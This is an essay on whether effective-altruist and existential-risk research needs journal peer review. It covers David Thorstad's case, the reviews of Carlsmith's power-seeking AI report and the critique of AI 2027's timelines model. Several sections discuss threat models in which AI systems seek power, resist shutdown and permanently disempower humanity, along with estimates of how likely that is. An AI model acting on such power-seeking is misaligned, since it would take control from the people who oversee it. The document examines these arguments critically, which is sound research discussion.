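# Peer review as a check on effective-altruist and existential-risk research

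## Thorstad's case for journal peer review

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good, and it directs large philanthropic funds. The name dates from 2011. The movement first became known for its work in global health, especially for steering donors towards charities that save the most lives per dollar, for instance by preventing malaria. Since then it has given a growing share of its attention to existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Artificial intelligence is now its main worry, followed by pandemics. The largest funder associated with the movement is Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in 2025. In *David Thorstad*, a podcast interview from early 2025 with one of the movement's critics, Pierson and Gibert say that Open Philanthropy raised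 its grant-making on global catastrophic risks by 700% between 2019 and 2022.

Decisions about that money rely on research that estimates how likely a catastrophe is and how far a grant could lower the odds. Much of this research is grey literature, meaning work that appears outside journals and academic presses, such as foundation reports, preprints, blog posts, and posts on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site. One reason is that journal review is slow. In the comments under *EA organizations should pay experts to peer review their paper drafts*, a forum post from May 2026, a mathematician said it usually takes six months or more, and sometimes years. Another reason is that anyone can post on the forum, with or without a doctorate. A third is that some journal editors don't want papers on the subject at all.

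People disagree about whether this research needs stricter checking before anyone acts on it. Some critics want much more of it to go through academic journals, and the philosopher David Thorstad has argued the case for journals at length. Others answer that paid expert reviewers, or open criticism after publication, work as well or better.

Thorstad is an assistant professor at Vanderbilt University. In 2020 he took a postdoctoral job at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, a research centre with ties to effective altruism. His contract set aside half his time for longtermism, roughly the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. He became a critic of the movement, though he admires its work on poverty. He thinks existential risk is far lower than its leading writers do. In *New blog*, Thorstad (2022) announced a site about the views and practices in effective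 altruism that he disliked, now called Reflective Altruism. In October 2025 he told Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that effective altruists had mainly funded his postdoc, and that he held a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he described as Silicon Valley money.

### Six features of journal review

In journal peer review, an editor sends a submitted paper to independent specialists, normally at least two, who assess it anonymously before publication. These referees write reports and recommend a verdict, and on their advice the editor accepts the paper, rejects it or demands changes. Outright acceptance is rare after the first reports and requests for revision are common, so the paper may go through several rounds before the editor makes a final decision.

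The degree of anonymity varies by field. In single-anonymous review, referees can be blunt because the author doesn't learn who they are. Double-anonymous review also hides the author's name from the referees, so that a famous name can't sway them. Triple-anonymous review hides it from the editor as well.

In a blog post of 24 June 2023, Thorstad divided this process into six features and compared the movement's practices with each.

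Thorstad first notes that leading scholars in a field edit its journals, and that those journals are independent of the people who submit to them. Blogs, podcasts and forums about effective altruism or AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) have no scholarly reputation, and in his view they lean heavily towards the movement's usual opinions. A reader can't easily tell whether a post did well there because the argument was good or because the audience already liked the conclusion.

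Thorstad also objects that forum comments arrive after a piece is published, too late to keep weak work from appearing. He adds that authors therefore can't revise in response, but he overstates this, since an online post is easier to revise than a journal article. The anonymous writers behind the forum account Omega, for example, published critiques of AI safety organisations in 2023 and told commenters that they had updated one of their recommendations. However, nobody on a forum can make an author revise. Thorstad grants that effective altruists sometimes seek informal feedback before they publish, but he points out that academics do this too and then also go through peer review.

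Thorstad objects that nobody selects forum commenters, and that few of them have spent years on the question they are commenting on. Journal editors choose referees, who usually have a doctorate and have published on the topic. He makes a milder version of this criticism of the reviewers foundations recruit.

Thorstad values anonymity because it makes reviewers more candid. Open Philanthropy, which commissioned outside reviews of some of its reports, tended to tell the authors who the reviewers were. Thorstad expects a reviewer in that position to be less critical, to protect relationships with the author and with the foundation that paid the fee. If the review is then published, most of its readers will be committed effective altruists, which gives the reviewer another reason to conform to their views. Thorstad is arguing from incentives and names no reviewer who actually softened a review.

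The remaining two features are the reviewers' power to reject a paper or demand changes, and a publication decision that is still open when the reviews come in. A reviewer hired by a foundation normally has no such power, and the foundation has more or less decided to publish by the time it receives the reviews. Thorstad had never heard of Open Philanthropy scrapping a report after bad reviews, though he acknowledged that it might have happened occasionally.

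A foundation could copy much of what Thorstad lists without using a journal, by hiring real specialists, keeping their names secret and consulting them before publication. Giving outsiders a veto over its own reports would be much harder. Commissioned review could still be a decent alternative if the benefit of journal review comes mostly from expertise and candour, but it is a poor substitute if most of the benefit comes from the veto.

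### Why he thinks it matters

Thorstad gives two reasons to care about journal peer review. The first is that it separates good manuscripts from bad ones and improves those that get through. As evidence, he cites a survey of researchers' attitudes and two studies that link reviewers' scores to later citations. The second is that it makes research more credible. Effective altruists make strong and controversial claims, and sceptical scholars won't spend time on them without the usual signs of serious work. He thinks this second reason should persuade even people who doubt the first.

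Thorstad gives an example from his own field. Suppose humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century. The chance of surviving 27 such centuries is 0.8 to the 27th power, or about one in 400. The long future that longtermists want to protect would then probably never arrive, and preventing a catastrophe now would do much less good than they suppose. Their argument therefore needs what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, on which risk is high now but will soon drop by several orders of magnitude and stay low for a very long time. A popular reason for believing it is that advanced AI, if it doesn't kill everyone, will protect humanity from everything else. Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that the longest written defence of this he could find was a forum comment of one or two paragraphs. Much philanthropic reasoning depends on that premise, and a referee would at least have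 asked for a fuller defence.

Thorstad also describes his own experience with referees. In a forum comment, he recalled arguing in a submitted paper that, under many assumptions, the value of reducing existential risk would be "far from astronomical". A referee found this too weak, so he changed it to the claim that short-term causes would often win outright. He leaves his personal probability estimates out of his papers, because he expects referees would make him remove them as inadequately supported. This is a kind of rigour, but a grantmaker choosing between malaria and AI needs at least a rough estimate, and a paper that met the standards Thorstad describes would leave it out. The referee also pushed him towards a bolder conclusion, though one might have expected a referee to urge caution.

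The evidence on credibility is thin, and not all of it favours Thorstad. One commenter in the 2026 forum discussion remembered that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, had put a paper through a good philosophy journal and concluded that the process took a long time, barely improved the work and brought little prestige. The commenter warned that this recollection might be wrong. In a comment under Thorstad (2024), *Blog update*, a philosophically trained reader noted that Thorstad's papers had appeared in very impressive journals, but that key effective-altruist organisations had, as far as he could see, briefly acknowledged them and moved on. These are only two anecdotes, but they suggest that journal publication adds credibility mainly with other academics, who may not be the people whose opinion decides where the money goes.

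### Funders, citations and an AI company

The June post belongs to a series on how the movement forms its beliefs. The first post, published on 29 April 2023, sets out Thorstad's broader concerns, beginning with money. Effective altruists had funded institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, $100,000 in prizes at a single conference symposium, and $1.5 million in prizes for short arguments about AI risk. He thinks such sums lend prestige to a topic and draw scholars to it. He thinks they can also bias published opinion without anyone intending it, because funders naturally reward work that agrees with them. He adds that grey literature often cites other grey literature by like-minded authors, which can make the views of a few connected people look like a consensus. Finally, he worries about deference to prominent figures, above all the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose record of predictions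 he considers poor.

Thorstad called these sketches and didn't claim to have defended them fully. Peer review would help with some more than others. A referee from outside the circle is well placed to notice that an author's sources all cite one another, but can do very little about funders' influence on the choice of topics, because that influence comes before the manuscript is written.

About ten effective altruists, most of them working on existential risk, had made similar complaints some months earlier in *Doing EA Better*, a post of over 20,000 words published in January 2023. Thorstad opens his own post with a passage from it. The group objected that the movement favours blog posts by prominent members with little relevant expertise, and that such posts are no substitute for studies reviewed by outside specialists. They signed collectively as ConcernedEAs and withheld their names because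 they feared that open criticism would harm their careers and chances of funding. This supports Thorstad's point about anonymity better than anything in his own post, because these critics, who acted somewhat like reviewers, say they would not have spoken under their own names.

Thorstad relies more heavily on a critique of Conjecture, a for-profit AI safety company in London. In *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, a group writing as Omega judged most of the company's public research to be of low quality, and doubted that all of it combined would meet the standard of a workshop paper, a fairly low bar in machine learning. The group suggested that Conjecture set up an internal review process. Thorstad remarks that this is far less demanding than journal review, and notes that the company called the document a hit piece and declined to answer it in detail.

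The example is weaker than Thorstad suggests. He describes Conjecture as "EA-sponsored", but its roughly $10 million came mainly from commercial investors. (The label has some basis, since one investor was Sam Bankman-Fried, then a major donor to the movement, and the company recruited heavily among effective altruists.) He also names Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, as a target of the same pushback, although the Conjecture critique praises some of Redwood's papers as more novel and more rigorous. The critique is itself grey literature, so its anonymous writers found the weaknesses Thorstad wanted exposed without going through a journal. They showed a draft to Conjecture and a few alignment researchers, then posted it on a forum.

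### How far the argument reaches

Much of the June post is about how "most scholars" consider the movement's work mostly below standard and not worth reading. Thorstad cites no survey of this opinion, only one that asked researchers about peer review in general. He also writes that "Almost any faculty member at a leading university will tell you the same." He may be right about the colleagues he talks to. But he told Pierson and Gibert that many good philosophers take existential risk seriously, including former colleagues at Oxford, and his June 2026 paper opens by listing eminent AI researchers who share the concern. Someone can believe in the risk and still think poorly of the forum posts about it. Nobody has measured how many academics hold either view, so his report is testimony from one well-placed person.

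Thorstad admits that his own blog fails his test. He writes that a post takes him perhaps four hours and nobody vets it, while a paper takes perhaps four months and goes through intensive review. This doesn't refute his argument, but it does mean that readers should give his post the weight he recommends for blog posts and check its claims.

A harder problem is that journals may not want the material. When Thorstad submitted a paper on AI and power-seeking to the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, an editor rejected it, partly out of concern that publishing even a critique "could lend legitimacy" to the arguments it criticised. An editor at another journal also rejected it. Thorstad largely sympathises. He says that journals don't answer forum posts, and that if his opponents want a reply they should write papers. But if editors think a subject isn't worth attention, they will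 reject its defenders as well as its critics, and insisting on journals then leaves the claims without referees. Thorstad answers that many of his opponents publish in top journals every year and could do so on this subject if they tried. That answer has some merit. *Philosophical Studies* published his paper against the singularity hypothesis, the idea that self-improving AI will quickly and far surpass human intelligence, and he could write it because the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Chalmers had already defended the idea in print.

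In June 2023, Thorstad asked only that effective altruists care more about peer review and make more use of it. He did not propose requiring funders to wait for a journal's decision, and he did not say which kinds of report should go to referees.

Thorstad went further in early 2025. Pierson suggested to him that an idea might start on a forum, but that somebody should then try to publish it in a journal, and that funding decisions should follow from the journal version. Asked whether that was fair, he replied, "You can't," meaning that the journal step can't be skipped. This is the clearest link he has drawn between journals and funding, though Pierson worded the proposal. He then turned immediately to randomised trials, which effective altruists used to demand before paying for a health programme, so perhaps he mainly wanted a return to rigorous evidence of any kind. The rule also can't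 cover research grants, since somebody has to pay for the papers before a journal can publish them, and Thorstad has accepted such grants himself.

By October 2025 he sounded more modest again, telling Haimes that he would like his opponents to submit to peer review, "but we, we could start with a paper." In the same conversation he said that anyone who moves money away from programmes that save a life for about $5,000 has a high bar to clear, but he didn't say that only a journal could certify that they had done so.

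Thorstad (2026) makes a related demand in his June paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, but it concerns the strength of arguments, not where they are published. He examines the fear that AI systems will seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. He separates three claims that people tend to conflate: that power would help many agents get what they want, that many agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He observes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank, because he cares about other things too. Only the third claim would justify the alarm, and he thinks a claim that strong needs "a correspondingly strong argument". He applies the same standard to policy. Such fears had by then helped bring about an international summit in Britain, a bill in the California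 legislature, and more than $600 million for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. He thinks the arguments so far don't support that much concern.

One of the arguments Thorstad rejects had already been through peer review. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues published theorems at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Roughly, they proved that if you shuffle the rewards an agent might attach to different outcomes in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffles favour keeping options open as favour shutting down. Thorstad accepts the mathematics but doubts that it predicts behaviour. He says there are many ways to harm an old lady who is trying to cross the street, but their number doesn't make him any more likely to choose one. He had told Pierson and Gibert that he was willing to answer this work because it had appeared at a good conference.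 The published paper also moved from avoiding shutdown to taking resources at everyone else's expense. It offered this step as a conjecture with little supporting argument, and the step was one of the first things Thorstad criticised.

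## The case for commissioned expert review

Funders and authors who don't want to wait for a journal can recruit expert reviewers themselves. Yarrow Bouchard argued for this in the May 2026 forum post *EA organizations should pay experts to peer review their paper drafts*. Specialists could also review a research proposal before the work starts, when a flaw in the method is still easy to fix, which journals seldom offer. Bouchard wants organisations to submit papers to journals as well.

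The cost is modest. In the comments, the mathematician who had described how slow journals are said that one recent review had taken 10 to 15 hours, and another commenter endorsed an estimate of $1,600 to $4,200 for three reviewers. Finding the right reviewers is harder. Bouchard originally recommended a review service, believing that a well-known academic publisher ran it, until the mathematician found no sign of the publisher on its website. A foundation that commissions reviews needs to know who is competent to judge what, just as journal editors do.

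### Carlsmith's 5% and his reviewers' estimates

The best-documented case is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report by Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith asked how likely AI systems are to take power from humanity by 2070. He focused on systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. These systems would also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from power over people.

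Carlsmith split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The table compares his figures with Thorstad's and with the median estimates of a group of forecasters who later reviewed the report.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Thorstad | Forecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines: building such systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 75% | 80% |
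| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 0.1% | 58% |
| High-impact failures: some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 0.5% | 5% |
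| Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.00002% | 1% |

Carlsmith multiplies the six probabilities to get his overall figure: 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%.

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the report. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith 2021) contains the reviews whose writers agreed to have them posted, along with some of Carlsmith's replies. Including later additions, there are twelve reviews, not counting the forecasters' reviews. Overall estimates of the risk range from one in five million (Thorstad) to above 77% (Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute).

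Thorstad's estimate is more than 200,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, and two premises account for most of the gap. His probability is 400 times lower for alignment difficulty and 80 times lower for disempowerment. With Carlsmith's figures for those two premises and his own for the other four, his estimate would have been about 0.7%. He was more confident than Carlsmith that people would be able to build such systems by 2070. His written objections concern the same two premises. He wanted a fuller positive argument that AI systems would seek power, and he doubted that humanity would lose power permanently. The first objection became the subject of his 2026 paper, which takes its premises from a later version of Carlsmith's argument.

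Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, disagreed in the other direction and also disliked the method. He gave 85%, 95% and 95% to the three premises of a shorter version of the argument. These multiply to 77%, and he thought even that was a little low. One of his reasons was what he called the multi-stage fallacy. Breaking an event into many steps and multiplying their probabilities is likely to give too small a number, because people forget to assume that the earlier steps have already happened, or avoid probabilities close to 100%. Two other reviewers, Daniel Kokotajlo (65%) and Eli Lifland (30%), also thought the argument's structure pushed estimates down.

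Soares also replaced Carlsmith's definition of the dangerous systems with a broader concept of his own, which he expected to work "mostly fine". So his 77% and Carlsmith's 5% aren't estimates of quite the same thing. An editor might have told Soares to use Carlsmith's definition, or told Carlsmith to explain why it was better.

### Thorstad's complaints and the public reviews

Thorstad's comparison of foundation reviews with journal review predicts several faults, and Carlsmith's reviews are open enough to check for some of them.

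Thorstad complained that foundations' reviewers often lack scholarly credentials. Five of the twelve public reviewers were academics: the philosophers Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Wallace and Thorstad himself, and an anonymous computer scientist. Most of the other seven worked on AI safety or belonged to the circle around effective altruism, though one of the seven, Leopold Aschenbrenner, described himself as "less steeped in the AI debate". The academics' median risk estimate was 2% and the others' was 9%, but this is weak evidence of a difference because the groups were small and the estimates varied widely. The academics weren't all outsiders either, since Thorstad and Tarsney both worked at the Global Priorities Institute. Wallace, a philosopher of physics, was closer to being one. He put the risk at 2% and suspected that people won't be able to build the AI systems in question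 until they understand a good deal about the systems' goals.

Thorstad was largely right about anonymity. According to the instructions at the top of Aschenbrenner (2021), *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy would share reviewers' answers with Carlsmith by default, though reviewers could send private remarks to a member of staff instead. They could also email or call Carlsmith with questions while they read, which was probably useful but not possible for a referee who wanted to stay anonymous. Two reviewers kept their names from the public. An academic economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to have it published in that format. The economist may have been harsher than the rest, or may just have disliked the format. Either way, readers are missing a review from economics, a discipline that none of the named academics represents.

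Politeness doesn't seem to have stopped the reviewers from disagreeing with Carlsmith, even though they knew that he and the public would read their reviews. Some praised the report, as Thorstad had predicted. Aschenbrenner called it "extremely useful and enlightening", and Soares called it clear and well-reasoned. But Aschenbrenner's estimate of the risk was ten times lower than Carlsmith's, and Soares's was fifteen times higher. Thorstad, whose own position had been funded mainly by effective altruists, was more dismissive of the risk than any other reviewer. However, these are only the reviewers who agreed to publish, and their reviews can't show whether others declined the invitation for fear of giving offence.

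The strongest complaint is that reviewers lacked power. Carlsmith had made the report public in April 2021, and Aschenbrenner dated his review 10 August. Carlsmith still called the report a draft, but no reviewer could have kept it from readers. Reviewers did get to argue with Carlsmith, and some of the argument was good. Aschenbrenner thought that competition would keep a dangerous AI system in check, much as other countries restrain China and society restrains Amazon. Carlsmith answered that humans also compete with one another, and this has not helped chimpanzees. Aschenbrenner also suggested that the US Navy could stop shipments of computer chips and missiles could destroy data centres. Carlsmith replied that most of the computing goes into training a system, so a finished one could be dangerous with a small share of the world's chips.

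Readers of a journal rarely see such exchanges. Here, readers can judge for themselves whether the objection or the reply is stronger, but nobody else was assigned to do so. A journal editor would have read both and decided whether Carlsmith had to change the text.

In a comment of 28 May 2026 under Bouchard's post, Thorstad recalled that Open Philanthropy used to commission quite a few academic reviews of its better-known reports. Not all the reviewers were enthusiastic, he wrote, and "there wasn't always action taken on those reviews." Bouchard hadn't known this, and replied that commissioning reviews and then ignoring them would be pointless. Thorstad didn't say which reports he meant or what action he would have wanted. It is hard to say what the right action would have been for Carlsmith's report. A revision that satisfied Thorstad would have needed a much stronger case that AI systems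 will seek power, while Soares thought the danger so plain that 5% was "much too low". If both had held a veto, there would probably have been no report at all. Journals avoid this problem by letting an editor overrule a referee, so the power to have reviews acted on, which Thorstad found missing, belongs in practice mostly to the editor.

### The superforecasters and the Oxford chapter

Open Philanthropy later paid for a much larger review. It gave the company Good Judgment a $231,000 contract to recruit superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate prediction, to read the report and make their own estimates. It also paid for forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human abilities in every area, would arrive. Twenty-one superforecasters wrote reviews, and Good Judgment classed ten of them as AI experts.

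When the superforecasters worked alone in 2022, their median overall estimate was 0.3%. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another, and more superforecasters joined. By May 2023 the median had risen to 1%. They were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three. They expected people to build AI systems that are hard to align, but also to contain the damage.

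Their survey included a new question about the multi-stage fallacy, with a reference to Soares, so at least one reviewer's criticism changed what Open Philanthropy paid for. The answers suggest that the worry had some basis, since the group's estimate depended a good deal on how the question was asked. Multiplying the six medians from May 2023 gives about 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% that the group gave overall. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because the median for each premise can come from a different person, so the product of the medians need not match the overall estimate. In a separate question, the group gave a 6% chance that loss of control over AGI would cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. They gave a 40% chance of its arriving by then. Together these imply about 2.4%, though over a much longer period.

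Carlsmith said he had moved somewhat towards the superforecasters, but not much. He didn't find their written arguments persuasive, and he wasn't sure how far to trust forecasters on questions that reach decades ahead, where nobody has much of a track record. He had already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower numbers than his. He also regarded the last premise as mostly a question of ethics, where skill at forecasting doesn't help. He conceded that higher numbers would have made him more confident, so lower ones had to count at least a little against his view. These answers are reasonable, but Carlsmith was judging his own critics, and an author who wanted to dismiss 21 unwelcome reviews could have said much the same.

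In May 2022, after most of the first reviews and before those of the superforecasters, he raised his own estimate from 5% to above 10%. This moved it further from the estimates of four of the five academics and closer to Soares's.

The report eventually went through academic review. Carlsmith cut it to less than half its length, and in 2025 Oxford University Press published it as a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, a peer-reviewed volume of 30 essays by supporters and critics. In the conclusion, Carlsmith puts the risk of permanent disempowerment within his lifetime at more than 10%, whereas the original report put it at 5% by 2070. One of the volume's three editors was Thorstad, whose own published estimate was about one in five million. Academic editors often publish work they think is mistaken if it makes a serious case, and it is to Thorstad's credit that he did so. But a grantmaker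 who wants to know which estimate is closer to the truth learns very little from the chapter's acceptance.

The chapter gave academic critics a text they could cite and answer, which commissioned reviews hadn't done in 2021. Thorstad answered it at length within about a year. This fits his view that scholars engage with scholarly publications, although he had already raised the core of his objection as a commissioned reviewer.

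### Private reviews and public ratings

John Halstead, a researcher in effective altruism, paid the expert reviewers from outside the movement to examine his book-length 2022 report on climate change and longtermism in depth. He described their work as very extensive and similar in depth to peer review, but acknowledged one difference, that he made the final decision to publish.

Critics asked to see the reviews. Halstead replied, among other things, that peer-reviewed papers on climate change also contain plain errors. No doubt they do, and that is a good reason not to treat a journal's name as proof. But readers still couldn't learn from this reply whether Halstead's reviewers found errors in his report, or whether he corrected them. Carlsmith's readers could see the serious doubts Thorstad and Wallace had, whereas Halstead's critics had to take his word for how closely his experts had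 read the report and how he had responded. Private reviews work well enough in journals because someone other than the author reads them and decides whether to publish. When the author makes that decision, publishing the reviews is the obvious substitute.

The Unjournal, an evaluation service that works mainly in economics and other social sciences, exists to publish reviews. Its staff choose research that is already public, in any format, and pay specialists to evaluate it. The specialists write reports and rate the work numerically, the authors can respond, and The Unjournal publishes the reports, ratings and any response. It never accepts or rejects anything. Its founders object to how much information journals discard. An Unjournal presentation says that an economics paper spends between six months and ten years in review, after which outsiders know only which journal accepted it. A set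 of ratings can record that a paper has excellent data and an overconfident conclusion. Researchers can also study public ratings, and *Just Ask the Model* used them to compare AI reviews with the human ones.

The Unjournal has evaluated work from within effective altruism, including a forecast of cultured meat production and a review of the discount rate used by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. A discount rate sets how much less a benefit counts if it comes later, so a small change to it can alter which charities look best. Few journal editors would want a paper about one organisation's choice of that number, even if a lot of money depends on it. Without commissioned review, research like this would often get no expert review.

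The Unjournal is less suited to existential-risk research, because its initial focus is quantitative social science and much of Carlsmith's argument is philosophical. Authors can also ignore a bad rating. But the rating stays public, and a funder who reads it can withhold money, which may hurt grant-funded researchers more than a journal rejection. This only works if funders read the evaluations and care about them.

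### Reviewers and the people who pay them

In the Carlsmith case, Open Philanthropy employed the author and solicited and collected the reviews. Even a scrupulous organisation would struggle to know whether reviewers in that arrangement were holding back.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, then researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, gave the best-known account of why people in the field might hold back criticism. Their paper *Democratising Risk*, published in December 2021, criticised the methods of existential-risk research and the narrow group of people who do it. In a forum post, Cremer said that she and Kemp had lost sleep, friends and collaborators over the work. According to her, senior scholars had told them privately that criticising central figures in effective altruism could make it impossible to get money from funders such as Open Philanthropy. She also said that some readers of the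 draft had assured them that the community welcomed criticism, and then tried to stop the paper's publication.

One commenter apologised for what they had been through, and said it gave reason to be more sceptical of apparent agreement within the community. Cremer's account is limited evidence because she named none of these people, so a reader can't tell how much they opposed the paper for being critical and how much because they thought it was poor. A fear of losing grants also doesn't prove that funders would have withheld them. But fear alone is enough to keep a reviewer quiet, and a year later ConcernedEAs gave the same reason for staying anonymous.

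Funders could reduce the problem by letting an outside body choose the reviewers and keep their names secret, even from the foundation that pays. Journals already do this, but they can't do much about who pays specialists' salaries. Thorstad and Tarsney would have been natural referees if Carlsmith had sent his report to a philosophy journal in 2021. The journal would have hidden their names from him, but they would still have worked at an institute with ties to the movement.

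## The case for open criticism after publication

Others argue that researchers should publish quickly, share their data and code, and invite criticism from anyone instead of waiting for chosen reviewers. They say this exposes errors within weeks, much sooner than a journal would, which matters in a field that moves as fast as AI. Critics also choose themselves, so no editor or foundation has to guess who is competent. Critics who are unpaid and write under a pseudonym also have little reason to soften their criticism.

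*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a good test of this view because its authors put their code online, offered money to people who found mistakes, and then received a long and hostile review. It describes month by month how AI might become superintelligent during 2027, with one grim ending and one more hopeful. It was published on 3 April 2025, and almost a million people visited the site within weeks. Two of its five authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, had earlier reviewed Carlsmith's report.

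### The time-horizon method

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, one of several research supplements to the story, estimated when an AI company would first have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extended a trend found by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives the systems software tasks and times skilled people on the same tasks. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate. METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months since 2024.

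The forecasters used an 80% success rate, a starting horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of about 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while his co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. Lifland also gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last.

On that curve, the horizon becomes infinite within a finite time. If the first doubling takes four months, the second takes 3.6, the third 3.24, and *n* doublings take 4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months, which never exceeds 40. The first 20 doublings take 35 months and stretch the horizon from 15 minutes to more than a century of full-time work. The infinitely many remaining doublings fit into the last five months. With the forecast's own figure of 4.5 months for the first doubling, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the start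 of 2029. The simulation stops before then, once the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. But it also assumes that better AI speeds up AI research, which brings every date forward.

### What titotal found

On 19 June 2025, eleven weeks after the scenario appeared, the pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist titotal (2025) published a critique of its timelines model, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. titotal objected that the forecasters had allowed for no uncertainty about the 10% figure, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model. They had also fixed the starting horizon at exactly 15 minutes, despite the wide error bars on METR's graph.

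In the most striking test, a Reddit user credited by titotal changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which puts AI about 36 doublings further back. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median moved out to 2035. The most likely date didn't move because the 40 months in the arithmetic above depend on the first doubling time and the 10%, not on the starting horizon.

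titotal also thought the grounds for the curve were weak. The forecasters had argued that companies now release models sooner after training them. But this makes recent progress look faster than it really was, so it counts against acceleration. They had also guessed that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be twice as easy as going from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks. titotal doubted this, partly because AI systems learn from examples and there are far more tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. As for the faster doubling since 2024, it might have been a one-time boost.

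The model also fitted the past badly. Run backwards, it implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI tools was 3% to 30%. A graph on the AI 2027 website did not come from the model, although readers took it for the model's prediction. Its caption gave 15% instead of 10%, and the graph left out METR's two earliest data points.

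Perhaps the most important objection was that METR had only eleven data points. titotal drew six curves that could all be said to fit them, given a plausible excuse for ignoring some of the points. The curves' forecasts for the arrival of superhuman coders ranged from less than a year away to never.

### What the authors accepted

Lifland had checked a draft of the critique for errors. His revised model, which treated the 10% figure as uncertain, appeared on the website on 8 June, before the critique came out. The authors paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Their organisation, AI Futures Project, replied at length that December in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

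The most serious mistake they conceded concerned the speed-up from AI research tools. In Lifland's version, AI multiplied the pace of research by 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 once a superhuman coder existed. Halfway between, the code used the geometric mean of the two, √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.1. Lifland had meant to apply the mean only to the gains above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.9. Fixing this alone delayed the median arrival by nine months and made the model fit the past much better. The corrections that titotal and Johnson prompted, together with a few small ones the authors added, moved Lifland's median under this method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

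The authors also dropped the argument about release dates and apologised for the graph, in which they later found a further bug. titotal had to correct a mistaken accusation that they had left a parameter out of their write-up.

The forecasters kept the accelerating curve and decided that they should have given it a probability above 45%. If an AI system can outdo people at tasks of every length, its horizon is infinite by definition, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. So if such a system is ever built, growth must speed up at some point. This is a good argument for some eventual acceleration, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts or how strong it is. Lifland's own intuitions about coding implied that doublings get about 7% easier between hours and weeks, and about 30% easier between weeks and years. He still kept a constant rate, now centred on 8%, because he found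 no better curve that was as simple.

The authors thought that uncertainty about the starting horizon would change little. They also rejected the nanosecond test, arguing that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because such a weak system would be on an earlier and slower part of the curve. That reply is reasonable, but the date still depends on two numbers that eleven data points couldn't determine.

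The underlying disagreement was about what a rough model is useful for. titotal wanted a model to have strong theory or a good fit to data, as in physics, before anyone based decisions on it. The authors answered that people have to make decisions anyway, such as whether to start law school, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

### Whether the critique was the peer review

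The economist Tyler Cowen thought the episode vindicated his view that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling." Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, called that absurd. "This is the peer! This is the review!" he wrote. The authors had published, a capable stranger had found mistakes, and the authors were fixing them.

A commenter on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and reasoning, replied that a journal would have arranged this scrutiny before publication. Fewer people would read the critique than had read the forecast, and most of the forecast's readers had neither the time nor the expertise to check the model themselves. The authors had also chosen which objections to act on, whereas an editor could have required them to address more. And journal review doesn't stop anyone from criticising a paper later, so a paper can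 have both.

An episode from August 2025 supports the commenter. METR measured the 80% horizon of OpenAI's new GPT-5 at 25 minutes. In the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a reader called this strong evidence against AI 2027's accelerating curve, because the graph had put the horizon at four hours by the end of the year. Two months earlier, titotal had explained on the same forum that the graph didn't come from the forecasting model. The faulty graph made the forecast look worse than it was. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April model that matched the scenario's dates, but at 0.66 times the pace shown on the graph.

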